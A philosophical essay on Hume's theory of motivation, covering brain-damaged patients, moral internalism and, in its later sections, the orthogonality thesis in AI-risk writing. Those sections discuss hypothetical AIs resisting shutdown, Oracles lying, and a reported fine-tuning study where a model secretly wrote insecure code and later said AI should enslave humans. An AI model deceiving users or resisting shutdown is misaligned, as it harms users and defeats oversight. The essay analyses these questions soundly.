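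Other studies make it doubtful that a single missing signal explains everything. *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy but not the speed* (2012) reviews earlier evidence that patients with ventromedial damage are inconsistent even in simple preferences among foods, colours or famous people. For example, they are more likely than others to prefer apples to pears, pears to plums, and plums to apples. Such choices don't require learning or foreseeing a loss, so the patients' preferences themselves may be less stable than other people's. This would also help to explain EVR's trouble with restaurants.

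Emotion doesn't always help people choose well. The Iowa group acknowledge that on some tasks these patients do better than healthy people. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* reports a similar advantage in a study of 33 healthy people and 17 patients with medial frontal damage, only one of whom had damage on both sides. A recent loss may make someone with normal emotions too nervous to take a good bet that a patient who feels less may accept.

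### Moral judgement without motivation?

Adina Roskies used these patients to argue against motivational internalism, the view that judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003), she calls them "walking counterexamples". She argues that internalists face a dilemma. Their claim is either too weak to be interesting or strong enough for evidence to refute, and she thinks the patients do refute the strong version:

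1. The patients make genuine moral judgements.
2. At least sometimes, they have no motivation to act on them.
3. So a moral judgement does not necessarily bring motivation.

For the first step, the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the patients' typically high scores on Lawrence Kohlberg's tests of moral reasoning, which ask what someone in a story ought to do and why. EVR's answers to ethical dilemmas also support it. The patients also differ from psychopaths, whose antisocial tendencies go back to childhood. EVR, for example, was a responsible adult for years before his operation, so he presumably knew what "wrong" meant. The evidence for the second step includes the patients' own reports and their weak skin responses to moral subjects.

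Critics of the first step object that the patients lack moral concepts, or that they use moral words only in an "inverted commas" sense, to report what other people call wrong, as the criminal did in court. Roskies (2006) mentions both objections and refers to work by Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine. Neither objection seems likely to hold for EVR, unless the operation removed concepts he had used for decades yet left him able to reason with them in tests.

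Kennett and Fine's more promising reply is that Roskies may have misdescribed the patients' first-person judgements or their motivation. Suppose EVR says that the man in a story ought to keep his promise to his wife. He is judging somebody else, in an office, with nothing at stake. This doesn't show that EVR thought "I ought to keep this promise" on the day he broke one to his own wife. Internalism is about first-person judgements like that one, and if Damasio is right that these patients often fail to reach a decision, EVR may never have made it. Roskies needs a patient who reaches a verdict about his own conduct at the time and is unmoved by it.

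It is just as hard to show that a patient had no motivation. Internalists require only *some* motivation, which other motives can outweigh. EVR may have had a slight desire to keep his promise and a stronger desire to do something else. Weak skin responses do not rule this out, because a person can be moved by a calm desire that she hardly feels. The gambling experiments also suggest that these responses may track uncertainty at least as much as value. The patients' reports that they feel little are better evidence, but they do not rule out slight motivation either.

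Even if Roskies is right about the patients, they would not refute Smith's weaker internalism, since he could say that the damage has made them practically irrational. He could also use the card game to give a new answer to her objection that this version is trivial. A patient who is trying to win and knows that deck B loses, yet keeps choosing it, seems irrational for reasons unrelated to morality. If the patients who ignored their moral judgements were the same ones who ignored what they knew about the decks, Smith could cite this as independent evidence of irrationality, so he would not be using the word merely to save his theory.

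### For Hume and against him

Readers have drawn two lessons from these patients. One is that Hume was right, because the patients can judge correctly and still not act on their judgement. The other is that reason and feeling are less separate than philosophers have supposed, because people who lose normal emotion reason badly about their lives. The first lesson rests mainly on the patients who kept choosing the bad decks even though they knew they should choose the others, and the second mainly on EVR, who couldn't work out which restaurant to choose.

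In the first failure, a patient learns that deck B loses money but, without the right feeling, keeps choosing it. These patients still have passions, since they are trying to win and they avoid a deck for a while after it has cost them a lot of money. The patient therefore acts against both his desire for money and his true belief about how to get it. This looks like support for Hume's thesis because his belief fails to move him, but so does the combination of belief and desire that Humeans say explains action.

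This is awkward for Sinhababu, because on his account a patient who wanted only to finish with as much money as possible would choose C or D. Sinhababu could say that the vivid sight of a $100 win strengthens the patient's desire for it, while the thought of a later loss is faint. Hume would similarly say that a violent passion had overcome a calm one. That may be correct, but then the patient chooses badly because one desire overrides another, and his case no longer shows that a belief is powerless without a desire.

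Kantians can also accept the facts. Korsgaard already allows that illness can stop people from responding to reasons, and brain damage can do the same. Knowledge alone might still guide a healthy person even if it fails to guide these patients.

The second failure suggests that feeling is part of good thinking about what to do. This contradicts the old view, which Hume also attacked, that passions mainly disturb reason. Hume could explain EVR's difficulty in his own terms. Which restaurant to choose is not just a question of fact, and someone without settled preferences could list facts about menus for ever. Damasio goes further than Hume, because he thinks emotion also affects which options we consider and how well we reason about them. If he is right, it is harder to say what reason *alone* can do, since healthy people seldom make practical decisions without feeling. But the patients who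 identified the bad decks did so without sweating before they chose them, so people can reach at least some correct judgements about what to do without this kind of signal.

Modern Humeans have a further reason to be careful with this evidence, because their theory is about desire, while Damasio's is about emotion and the body. On Smith's account, someone can have a desire without feeling anything, so a missing skin response does not show that a desire is missing. And if Fellows and Farah are right, the patients who went back to deck B may have been repeating a response that had won them money before. If so, they were acting largely from habit, and their choices are little evidence of whether someone who acts on a judgement also needs a desire.

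## Does it follow that any beliefs can be combined with any goals?

The necessity claim, that no one ever acts without a desire, could be true even if knowledge limits what a person can want. Hume's remark about the scratched finger encourages readers to infer from it the much stronger claim that someone could learn every fact there is and still have any goals at all.

### A mind with one rule

Tolly, an imaginary burrowing animal, has a brain that follows a fixed rule. Whenever she believes that one of her pups is cold, she comes to want it to be warm. She then lies down beside it, because she believes that this will warm it. Tolly never acts without a desire, since her belief that the pup is cold moves her only by giving her one. So the necessity claim is true of her. Yet she can't believe that a pup is cold and be indifferent to it, so one combination of belief and desire is impossible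 for her.

It doesn't follow, because someone could build a mind that can't hold certain beliefs without having certain goals. Noggle's computer, for example, pursues whatever a statement describes as its goal, so it can't accept the statement and lack the goal.

Tolly's rule is an accident of her biology, since another animal could know its pup was cold and not care. But the necessity claim is consistent even with a link between belief and desire that holds in every possible mind. If Margaret Little is right, no possible creature could fully understand how to live and lack the matching desire, yet people with that understanding still act on desires.

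The separability claim rules out any link of this strength, but it doesn't imply that every combination is possible, because it concerns one belief and one desire at a time. Tolly's cousin might want a pup to be warm whenever she believes both that it is cold and that it is hers, even though neither belief alone guarantees the desire. Sinhababu avoids this gap by attributing to Hume the view that no belief "or combination of beliefs" is enough to create a desire through reasoning. The separability claim also doesn't rule out that a belief might prevent a desire.

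The stronger claim, which we can call free recombination, is that any set of beliefs a mind could have can be combined with any set of intrinsic desires a mind could have. The claim is limited to intrinsic desires because nobody disputes that a desire for a means depends on beliefs. For example, Anna could not want her tablets as a cure while believing that they cure nothing.

A Humean needs further premises to conclude that any beliefs can be combined with any goals. Beliefs and desires must be distinct, with no necessary connection between them, and there must be no other limit on which goals a mind can have. If the conclusion is meant to cover minds that reason perfectly, the generation claim, that reasoning from beliefs alone cannot produce a new desire, must also be true.

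### Distinct existences

Hume held that no object, considered in itself, implies the existence of any other. We expect a flame to be hot, but only because experience has taught us to, and we can imagine a cold one. Modern Humeans apply this principle to the mind:

1. Distinct things have no necessary connection with each other.
2. A belief and a desire are distinct things.
3. So no belief necessarily brings a desire with it.

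Step 1 is plausible only if "distinct" means more than "different". A triangle is different from any one of its sides, yet it could not exist without that side. So a Humean must mean that neither thing is even partly made up of the other, which makes step 2 harder to defend. That leaves room for Little to say that motivation is part of a full moral understanding, as a side is part of a triangle.

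In his part of the symposium by Smith and colleagues, Smith asserts step 2 without arguing for it. He says that believing the world is a certain way is quite different from wanting to do something in light of that belief. This is hard to deny for the belief that antibiotics cure infections, but less obvious for the belief that one ought to take them.

Noggle doubts that even examining the brain could settle the matter for beliefs of the second kind. Suppose that brain states are built like sentences. When Ben thinks that he ought to get treatment, one part of the state stands for his getting treatment, another stands for "ought", and a third marks the whole as a belief. A Humean could treat the last two parts as a single mark of wanting, and call the same state a desire to get treatment. Noggle argues that nothing in the state itself favours either description. If Noggle is right, Ben has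 one state that can be described in two ways, rather than a belief and a desire that could be distinct. The argument does not apply to ordinary factual beliefs, because they contain no "ought" that a Humean could redescribe in this way.

*Against a Besire Theory of Moral Judgment* argues that even a moral judgement is distinct from the matching desire, because a change in someone's body can end the desire while the belief endures. For example, a nurse may still judge that she ought to sit with a dying patient but lose all wish to do so when she is faint with hunger. If that happens even once, the judgement does not guarantee the desire. But her wish to stay may still be there, outweighed by her wish to eat. Little could also say that hunger has stopped her from seeing the situation fully.

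### What we can imagine

Humeans can also ask whether we can imagine someone who has the belief but lacks the desire. Smith (1997) discusses an example from Alfred Mele. On a certain planet, most adults have a standing desire to do what morality requires, and they cannot try to meet its requirements without that desire. One woman, who believes that she is morally required to do something, becomes deeply depressed after a traumatic experience and says she no longer has any motivation to do it. Psychologists' lie-detector tests, brain scans and tests of behaviour all suggest that she has the belief and no desire. Mele concludes that if this story is coherent, a moral belief does not have to bring motivation.

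Smith replies that we can tell the same story about a woman who is not depressed and whose tests reveal no irrationality. That story seems just as coherent, so it would also refute his own weaker view that a *rational* person's moral belief motivates her. He thinks that he and his opponents should both object to the first sentence of Mele's story. On their views, people with moral beliefs need no standing desire to be moral, and Mele, by giving the inhabitants such a desire, has already assumed that moral beliefs don't motivate on their own.

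Smith has his own theory to defend, but his diagnosis seems right. The psychologists' tests can't settle the question either, because a lie detector could at most show that the woman sincerely thinks she has the belief. If having the belief involved being motivated, she would be mistaken.

A more general difficulty with this method is that we can be wrong about what we have imagined. Hume thought that nothing we can clearly imagine is impossible. But a child can imagine a mathematician announcing the largest prime number, though there can't be one. She has imagined only a person making an announcement, not what would have to be true for it to be correct. Likewise, someone who imagines a woman with a moral belief and no motivation may have imagined only a woman who says certain things and stays in bed.

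For ordinary factual beliefs, Humeans can cite actual cases rather than imagined ones. Some people know that others are suffering and don't care, so it is possible to have that belief without caring. The claim that any beliefs can be combined with any goals is therefore best supported for beliefs about plain facts, and most open to dispute for beliefs about what is good or what one ought to do.

### What the generation claim adds

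Smith holds that if Ben believes he ought to get treatment but doesn't want it, he is less than fully rational. Smith can therefore accept that any belief can be combined with any desire in some mind, but deny that this is true of minds that reason perfectly. Only a Humean who adds the generation claim can say that someone might reason perfectly from all the facts and acquire no new intrinsic desire.

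But the generation claim would not by itself establish free recombination. Tolly's belief that her pup is cold causes her desire that it be warm, without any reasoning. Some human beliefs may cause desires in the same way, as may have happened when Roberta watched the film about textile workers. A mind with such beliefs could not combine them with just any goals, even if it never reasoned from the beliefs to the goals.

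### Concepts and goals

Some desires require beliefs. For example, nobody can want to checkmate an opponent without the idea of checkmate, which requires some beliefs about how the pieces move. Minds that know very little therefore can't combine any beliefs with any goals. Smith thinks that infants, magpies and great white sharks all have intrinsic desires and beliefs about means. But they lack the concepts needed to believe that they could be open to criticism for failing to do what they have reason to do, so they could not want to avoid such criticism.

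This limit matters less as a mind learns more, since someone who understands chess, money and morality has the concepts for a great many goals. But learning can also take goals away. Hume observed that a passion yields once we correct the belief behind it. Suppose a man's deepest wish is to serve Zeus, and he becomes convinced that Zeus doesn't exist. He may still wish that Zeus existed, but he can no longer try to serve him. At least for goals that involve things that don't exist, a well-informed mind has fewer options than an ignorant one.

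Some philosophers also think that we can't want something unless we see something good in it. Elizabeth Anscombe thought we would not understand a man who said he wanted a saucer of mud but had no use for it and could say nothing in its favour. If she was right, every human desire comes with a belief that its object is good in some way. Smith's sharks want things without having any such belief, however, and he thinks that perverse people are sometimes moved by considerations that they themselves take to count *against* what they do. Even if Anscombe was right about people, the limit on which beliefs and goals they can combine would be slight, because there is something to be said for almost anything, even a saucer of mud if the man likes the smell of rivers.

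### Making sense of a mind

Donald Davidson and David Lewis pointed to a different kind of limit. We can't see other people's beliefs and desires, so we attribute them together, in whatever way makes the best sense of what people do. Suppose a man opens his umbrella whenever it rains. We could explain this by saying that he wants to stay dry and believes that umbrellas keep the rain off, or that he wants to get soaked and believes that umbrellas let the water through. We choose the first explanation because we assume that his beliefs fit what he has seen and that he wants the sorts of things a person with his history would want. For Davidson and Lewis, meeting such assumptions is part of having a mind. On their view, no creature could have a combination of beliefs and desires that made nonsense of everything it did.

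Sinhababu considers whether someone could want to move his hand without believing that he would move his hand by moving it. Perhaps such a person could daydream happily about moving it but be unable to act. Sinhababu also mentions the possibility that nothing the person did could count as a sign that he lacked the belief, in which case the combination would make no sense. He leaves the question open.

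Limits of this kind apply to a whole set of beliefs and desires, and they leave room for very odd goals. Suppose Edgar wants, for its own sake, to touch every lamp-post in Leeds. He buys maps, plans efficient routes, keeps a record, and is upset when the council removes a post before he reaches it. We can easily understand what he wants because his actions and feelings fit the goal. It would be much harder to attribute the goal to someone who believed that there were lamp-posts in Leeds but stayed at home and felt nothing when he heard that the council was removing them.

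Davidson asked for more than coherence. He thought that in interpreting people we must find them, by our own standards, mostly right about the world and attached to what is good. If this were a condition on having a mind, a creature whose basic goals were all foreign to us could not have goals. That seems too strong, because Edgar's maps and routes would be evidence of his goal even if he cared about nothing else, and our failure to share any of a creature's goals doesn't show that it has none.

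### Possible, rational and likely

"Any beliefs can go with any goals" can mean at least four things:

- Logically possible: some mind, however it works, could have the combination.
- Psychologically possible: a mind of a particular kind, such as a human one, could have it.
- Rationally permissible: someone could have it without being open to rational criticism.
- Likely: minds with those beliefs often have those goals.

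One possible mind is enough to establish the logical claim, which makes it easier to defend than the others. Many disputes about moral motivation are about this claim. Swartzer's *Humean Externalism and the Argument from Depression*, for example, treats the denial of internalism as the claim that an exception is possible.

Tolly's case illustrates the difference between the logical and psychological claims. She can't be indifferent to a cold pup, but another animal could be. Human psychology may have similar limits. Perhaps no actual person could prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger, but Hume claimed only that the preference would not be contrary to reason.

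Hume's claim is therefore about what is rationally permissible, and he based it on his view that reason can object only to what is false. Neither the necessity claim nor the separability claim implies it. Smith observes in the symposium that reason may require someone to care about justice even if it is a contingent fact that he does, because it is also a contingent fact that he is rational. Similarly, the fact that people make arithmetic mistakes every day does not make those mistakes permissible. In a footnote, Smith says that someone who thinks morality is a requirement of reason can agree that desires are part of what moves us.

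The generation claim offers a better route to Hume's conclusion. Sinhababu notes that if everyone to whom a rational requirement applied could reason in accordance with it, people could reason their way to new desires whatever they wanted beforehand. His version of the generation claim rules this out. One could therefore argue:

1. If reason required everyone to care whether the world survives, then anyone could reason his way to caring.
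2. By the generation claim, a man with no relevant desire can't do this.
3. So reason does not require him to care.

But step 1 is doubtful. A man with a paranoid delusion may be unable to reason his way out of it, and we still call the delusion irrational. Perhaps a rational person also cares about the world, and someone who can't reason his way to caring is less rational than he could be.

Sinhababu does not rest the Humean theory on any view about what reason requires. If rationality turned out to require everyone to want pleasure, he says, it would be strange for the theory to imply that this desire could not move anyone. Hubbs (2015), in *On Humean Explanation and Practical Normativity*, argues that explaining actions in the Humean way limits what one can say about what people ought to do. If he is right, Smith cannot combine a Humean account of motivation with requirements of reason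 as freely as he supposes. But the necessity claim does not establish this without a separate argument about how explanation and justification are related.

Smith has changed his own case for such requirements. He originally claimed that the desires of all possible fully rational beings would converge. If all actual people happened to want only pleasure, he explains, their agreement would be an accident, and people in some other possible world might agree on something else. In 2024 he conceded that his argument for convergence had failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, "Shinger" and "Shcanlon", who each consider and reject the other's premises, and who end up with different moral views and correspondingly different desires. We can't say which of them started from bad premises without already assuming what ideal reasoners would want.

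Smith now begins from the idea of an agent. Some kinds of thing come with their own standard, so that a good parasite is one that succeeds in living off its host. He argues that a good agent, likewise, reliably does what it has most reason to do. Agents can be obstructed by conflicts between what they want now and what they will want later, and by other agents. Smith concludes that the best agents would want, for its own sake, everyone to be able to learn and to satisfy their desires, and would also want not to interfere with anyone. Someone who lacked these desires would be open to rational criticism. Hume's man, who would let the world perish to spare his finger, would be a clear example.

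A Humean can object that what protects me from interference is other people's desire not to interfere, not my own. Smith answers that ideal agents live among other ideal agents. But it isn't clear why my quality as an agent should depend on the quality of the agents around me, or why someone who would do badly by this standard is therefore irrational. These are reasonable doubts about Smith's argument, but they do not show that the man is rationally blameless. Anyone who thinks he is needs a separate argument, such as Hume's.

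How likely a combination is depends on where minds come from. A person who cares about nothing except lamp-posts is logically possible but very unlikely. Noggle notes that many of our basic motives come from bodily drives and instincts. An animal that knew its pups were cold and did not care would leave few descendants. We should therefore expect most mothers of Tolly's kind to want what she wants, even if the belief itself does not require it.

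## Why do writers on AI risk cite this theory?

Suppose that engineers build a machine far more intelligent than any human being. One reason people give for not worrying about it is that a machine so clever would also be good. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe an unspoken assumption of this kind, that better performance makes an AI system more moral. In steps, the hopeful argument runs:

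1. A sufficiently intelligent machine would discover what is good.
2. A mind that believes something is good necessarily wants it.
3. So the machine would want what is good.

Step 2 is a strong form of motivational internalism. Some writers on AI risk cite Humeans who accept the separability claim because those Humeans deny Step 2.

### The job Bostrom gives to Hume

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the view that "more or less any level of intelligence" could go with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is something a mind pursues for its own sake, like the object of an intrinsic desire. Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph, with a possible machine at almost every point. He thinks we can easily conceive of an AI that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay,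 or to make as many paperclips as possible. He also thinks such an AI would be easier to build than one with human values.

By "intelligence" Nick Bostrom means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He allows a few exceptions to his thesis. For example, a very unintelligent system might be unable to hold complex goals, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

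Bostrom cites Hume to answer the objection that enough intelligence might bring certain beliefs with it, and that these beliefs would necessarily produce certain motivations. He replies that, for Hume, "belief and motive are separate". This separability claim answers the objection. Bostrom also introduces Hume as holding that action requires a desire, but that necessity claim would not answer it. A machine might need a desire for everything it did and still acquire the right desire whenever it learned what was good, just as Tolly acquires one whenever she learns that her pup is cold.

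Bostrom cites Smith, Lewis and Sinhababu as modern defenders of the theory, but their views do not all support his argument equally. On Smith's account, a machine that was rational in his sense would be motivated by its moral beliefs. Sinhababu holds that reasoning from beliefs alone cannot produce a desire, but he claims this only about human psychology, and it need not hold for machines. Both views are compatible with Bostrom's argument, which requires only that some possible minds are highly intelligent and unmoved by what is good.

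Nick Bostrom avoids the difficulty about rationality by making a claim only about intelligence. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains normally, except that he never cares about pains on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on this, because the man could still be excellent at predicting and planning. A machine that was indifferent to its own moral judgements might likewise be irrational by Michael Smith's standard and still be very good at achieving its goals.

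Bostrom says that his orthogonality thesis could be true even if the Humean theory is false, for any of three reasons. A machine might have desires strong enough to override any motivation that came from its beliefs. It might become arbitrarily intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that motivate. Or its design might be so alien that nothing in it corresponded to a belief or a desire, in which case the Humean theory would not apply to it.

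Bostrom's thesis is about which machines are possible, but other writers have gone further and used Hume to predict what machines will do. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), a survey of research on making highly capable AI safe, cites him for the view that no one can rationally derive a passion, which is close to the generation claim. It concludes that an AI will use its intelligence to achieve its goals and will not decide that they are pointless.

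### Armstrong's machines

In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Stuart Armstrong tries to defend the thesis without a theory of motivation. He sets aside the dispute about moral truth and asks which goals we could program into a machine. In his version, highly intelligent agents could have more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not impossibly complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He excludes, for example, a goal that would take five planets' worth of material to describe.

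One of his arguments uses AIXI, a mathematical design for an ideal agent that pursues whatever reward its designer specifies. Nobody could build AIXI, because no computer could carry out its calculations. But if an agent like it, with some goal G, designed a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue G, that machine would be possible even though its designer is not. Someone who denies that any efficient machine could have goal G must say that this agent would fail to design one, and so would a human society with a million years and vast resources.

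This makes the denial sound far-fetched but does not refute it, because the imaginary designer can succeed only if a machine with goal G is possible, which is the point in dispute.

Armstrong's practical constructions are more persuasive. A man holding a gun to your head could make you work hard at almost anything without changing how intelligent you are. Armstrong suggests combining the gunman and his victim in one program. One part would plan as well as a human being and care above all about its own survival. The other would be a simple monitor that checked progress towards a goal G and punished the planner if there was none. The whole system would then pursue G with all the planner's ability.

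This would work even if Hume was wrong about moral beliefs. The planner might believe G was wicked and feel some motivation to resist, but it would still obey if it cared more about surviving. Armstrong points out that people will do terrible things for a salary, such as organising the logistics of a genocide.

To cover machines more intelligent than people, he imagines an "Oracle", a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. A human-level AI with goal G, connected to the Oracle, could ask it what each possible action would lead to and choose the one that served G best. Together they would amount to a superintelligence with goal G.

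A believer in step 2 can reply that if knowing what is good always made a mind want it, an Oracle that knew might lie or refuse to answer in order to protect people from G. Armstrong says that anyone who rejects the orthogonality thesis has to accept that Oracles are impossible. He finds this hard to believe, because every superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its actions, and it would be strange if it lost this general skill whenever its goals changed.

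Armstrong also argues against the idea that all superintelligent machines would converge on the same few goals. People with immoral goals who suspected this would try to prevent it, and the idea implies that they would all fail. He concedes that his arguments do not prove the orthogonality thesis for machines that people could build, but he thinks they make it more likely.

### Arguments that compel everyone

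Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who was among the first to warn about AI risk, makes a different objection to the hopeful argument. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, he argues that for any argument, however convincing we find it, some possible mind would not accept it. If he is right, no proof of what is good could compel every intelligent machine to accept it and act on it.

He begins by counting the minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits or fewer. There are about two to the power of a trillion of them, so a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false. This is suggestive, but a large number of cases does not by itself show that an exception exists. For example, there are infinitely many whole numbers, and none has two different prime factorisations.

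Yudkowsky also describes how the exception could work. Suppose a transistor in some machine puts out +3 volts when the machine accepts the argument. The laws of physics would allow someone to build an almost identical machine with an extra part that sets the transistor to −3 volts at that moment, so that the machine rejects the argument. He concludes that being compelling is "a property of minds that process arguments", not of arguments on their own.

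The extra part shows that some mind could reject the argument, but not that it would be as intelligent as the original. A machine that rejected a proof in arithmetic, for example, would start getting sums wrong. *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* points out that Yudkowsky means his conclusion to cover every subject. It was prompted by a report that someone had cited the conclusion as a decisive refutation of moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. The conclusion can't be a decisive refutation, since it applies equally to physics. To assess the orthogonality thesis, we need to know whether a machine unmoved by moral arguments would be worse at anything else.

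In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky argues that a machine could want paperclips for their own sake without having a blind spot or any other defect. If aliens offered us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for each paperclip we made, we would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. We would have to answer questions such as "How many paperclips would this plan produce?", and the machine would have to answer the same ones. Yudkowsky calls the claim that no defect is needed the strong form of the thesis. The weak form is only that a machine with such a goal is possible, however twisted or inefficient its design might have to be.

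Yudkowsky also cites Hume, but for his remark that writers on morality slide from statements about what *is* the case to statements about what *ought* to be. Yudkowsky needs only a modest version of this, that we can answer plain factual questions without first deciding what ought to be. We can find out whether the sun is shining without deciding whether to go outside. A machine that dismantled someone to make paperclips would not be disagreeing with us about the value of human life, because it would never have considered the matter. This defence does not depend on any view about whether beliefs can motivate.

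### Could the machine think better of its goal?

If people can question their own goals, it seems that a far more intelligent machine should be able to as well. Müller and Cannon's *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (*Ratio*, 2021) uses this idea to object to the standard argument that AI could destroy humanity. The argument's first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of our control. Its second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon think the two premises use different notions of intelligence. A machine out of our control would need general intelligence like ours, only greater, but the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal.

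Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. Writers on AI risk expect such a machine to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and perhaps that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it could realise these things but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. An adult playing chess with a child can see that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. If the machine can think about its power supply as well as the board, it seems arbitrary to say that it could never look beyond its goal.

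In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replies to Müller and Cannon that a machine could question its goal and still keep it. A paperclip-making AI might wonder whether it should protect ecosystems instead. To decide, it needs a standard for comparing goals, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. By that standard, changing its goal is almost always a bad idea. Yudkowsky makes the same point with the example of a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse it, because he doesn't want anyone to be killed and can foresee what he would do after taking it.

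This explains why a machine that judges everything by one standard would keep that standard. But as Häggström admits, his reply is slightly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal. Many people do not seem to have one. They move abroad, have children or take up a religion, knowing that this may change what they care about. A machine that worked like them might give up paperclips after reflection. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), suggests that people's final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. But someone who gives up a career to care for strangers has surely changed more than how she satisfies those drives. The better reply is that the orthogonality thesis requires only that some machines could keep their goals.

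Even a machine with one fixed standard would sometimes change its goal. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI captures the paperclip-maker and threatens to destroy it, along with every paperclip in reach, unless it adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it obeys, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. Since obeying leads to more paperclips, it rewrites its goal. He, James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy use cases like this in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) to argue against a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, on which almost any pairing of intelligence and goal could last in *any* environment. The cases don't refute the weaker claim that for almost any pairing there is *some* environment in which it could last.

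Müller and Cannon also consider whether Hume could rescue the argument for AI risk, since a machine might see that its goal was wrong and lack the motivation to change it. They answer that this assumption needs its own defence. They also ask whether a superintelligence without motivation is possible and, if so, whether it would be dangerous. But a Humean need only suppose that the machine lacks moral motivation, and it could still want paperclips as much as ever. Their demand for a defence is fair, however, because opponents of the Humean theory dispute that a machine could recognise its goal as wrong without being motivated to change it.

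### Is the thesis true by definition?

Some critics object to Bostrom's definition of intelligence. If "intelligence" means whatever gives a mind beliefs and plans but no desires, then of course it can go with any desire. This resembles the complaint that the Humean theory is true by definition. Yudkowsky replies that the word does not matter. If a machine can build structures that enclose a star and collect its energy, we gain nothing by refusing to call it intelligent just because its goals are unreasonable.

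That is a good reply to anyone who hopes to remove the danger by redefining a word. But the complaint still raises a real question about whether a machine could become superhumanly good at prediction and planning without also acquiring certain desires.

*The domain of orthogonality* argues that if moral truths motivate whoever grasps them, a machine that wanted to turn everyone into paperclips would not go through with it. The machine would have to expect resistance and predict what people would do. People's behaviour depends on their morals, so it would have to learn about those too. If that involved grasping the moral truths themselves, the machine would come to care about them and would not harm anyone. The argument would rule out many combinations of high intelligence and harmful goals, though not goals whose pursuit people would never notice or could not stop. The author admits to some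 wishful thinking.

The weak point is the step from knowing people's morals to sharing them. An anthropologist can predict what a community will condemn without condemning it herself. Likewise, the machine could believe that people think killing is wrong, and use this to predict what they will do, without believing that killing is wrong. *The domain of orthogonality* allows that implicit knowledge of moral truths might not motivate action.

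Häggström says that for morality to constrain every superintelligence, there would have to be objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to learn them, and any such agent who knew them would have to act on them. He calls this a "tall order" and doubts it, though he does not rule it out. The ideas behind it do have support. Dung reports that among specialists in the philosophical foundations of ethics who answered a 2020 survey, about 65 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism, while about 41 per cent favoured internalism and 45 per cent externalism. Many internalists hold only a conditional view, like Smith's, and a machine might not meet the condition.

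Dung argues that even strong internalism would not protect us. If a machine said that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, internalists could say that it never sincerely made the judgement, as they say of apparent amoralists. Dung comments that this "is not comforting". His reply works against internalists who treat their view as a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. It does not answer Little's view that full moral understanding is a real cognitive achievement and that a mind without motivation has missed something. But Little would have to show that what it has missed would make it worse at prediction or planning.

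### Evidence from trained systems

Almost everything so far has concerned what is possible. Bostrom says in a footnote that his thesis does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent machine whatever goal we choose. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* argues that people replace this modest thesis with a stronger one, which exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. To learn which goals machines are likely to have, we need to know how people build the machines.

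*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls a complete separation of intelligence from values "highly unrealistic". Perception, learning and reasoning evolved, so what an animal learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is reasonable for animals such as Tolly, but engineers can train a machine on tasks that have nothing to do with its survival. Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters ethically may depend on each other, so that we could not easily remove the ethical part without damaging the rest. If Railton is right, this would apply to machines too, and an intelligent but immoral machine would be possible but unlikely.

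Dung thinks current training methods suggest that a system's skill is independent of whether its goal is worth pursuing. In reinforcement learning, engineers choose a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does, and the system learns to raise its score. Engineers can train a system to do very well by almost any such rule, with some limits, such as that the rewards must not be too rare. Programs that learn video games often collect points in ways the designers did not intend, and one can end up moving in circles indefinitely because this scores well.

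These systems are skilled at narrow tasks. Dung leaves open whether engineers could also train a system to solve a wide range of real problems with almost any reward function. He must also assume that the reward function determines the system's final goal. A program that circles for points has learned to do what earned points in training, but it is less clear that it wants points for their own sake.

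Experiments on language models test a different sort of independence by changing what a model does in one narrow task and looking for changes elsewhere. In 2025 Jan Betley and his colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it answered coding requests with code that contained security holes, without telling the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a small set of selected questions, it gave malicious answers about 20 per cent of the time, saying for instance that AI should enslave human beings. The original model never did so. The training did not have this effect when the users in the examples instead asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

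The training examples taught the model nothing new about slavery or human beings. If its answers reveal its aims, then much the same knowledge can accompany either kind or malicious aims, which supports the claim about possibility. But it is far from certain that they do, since most of its answers were still harmless, and a model may produce malicious text without having malicious goals.

The result also bears on which goals a trained machine is likely to have. The code was equally insecure in both versions, so something like a readiness to harm the user seems to have spread to other topics. If aims tend to occur together, that would not contradict Bostrom, whose thesis is only about how goals relate to intelligence. But it would make some sets of goals much more likely than others in a trained machine, even if every set is possible.
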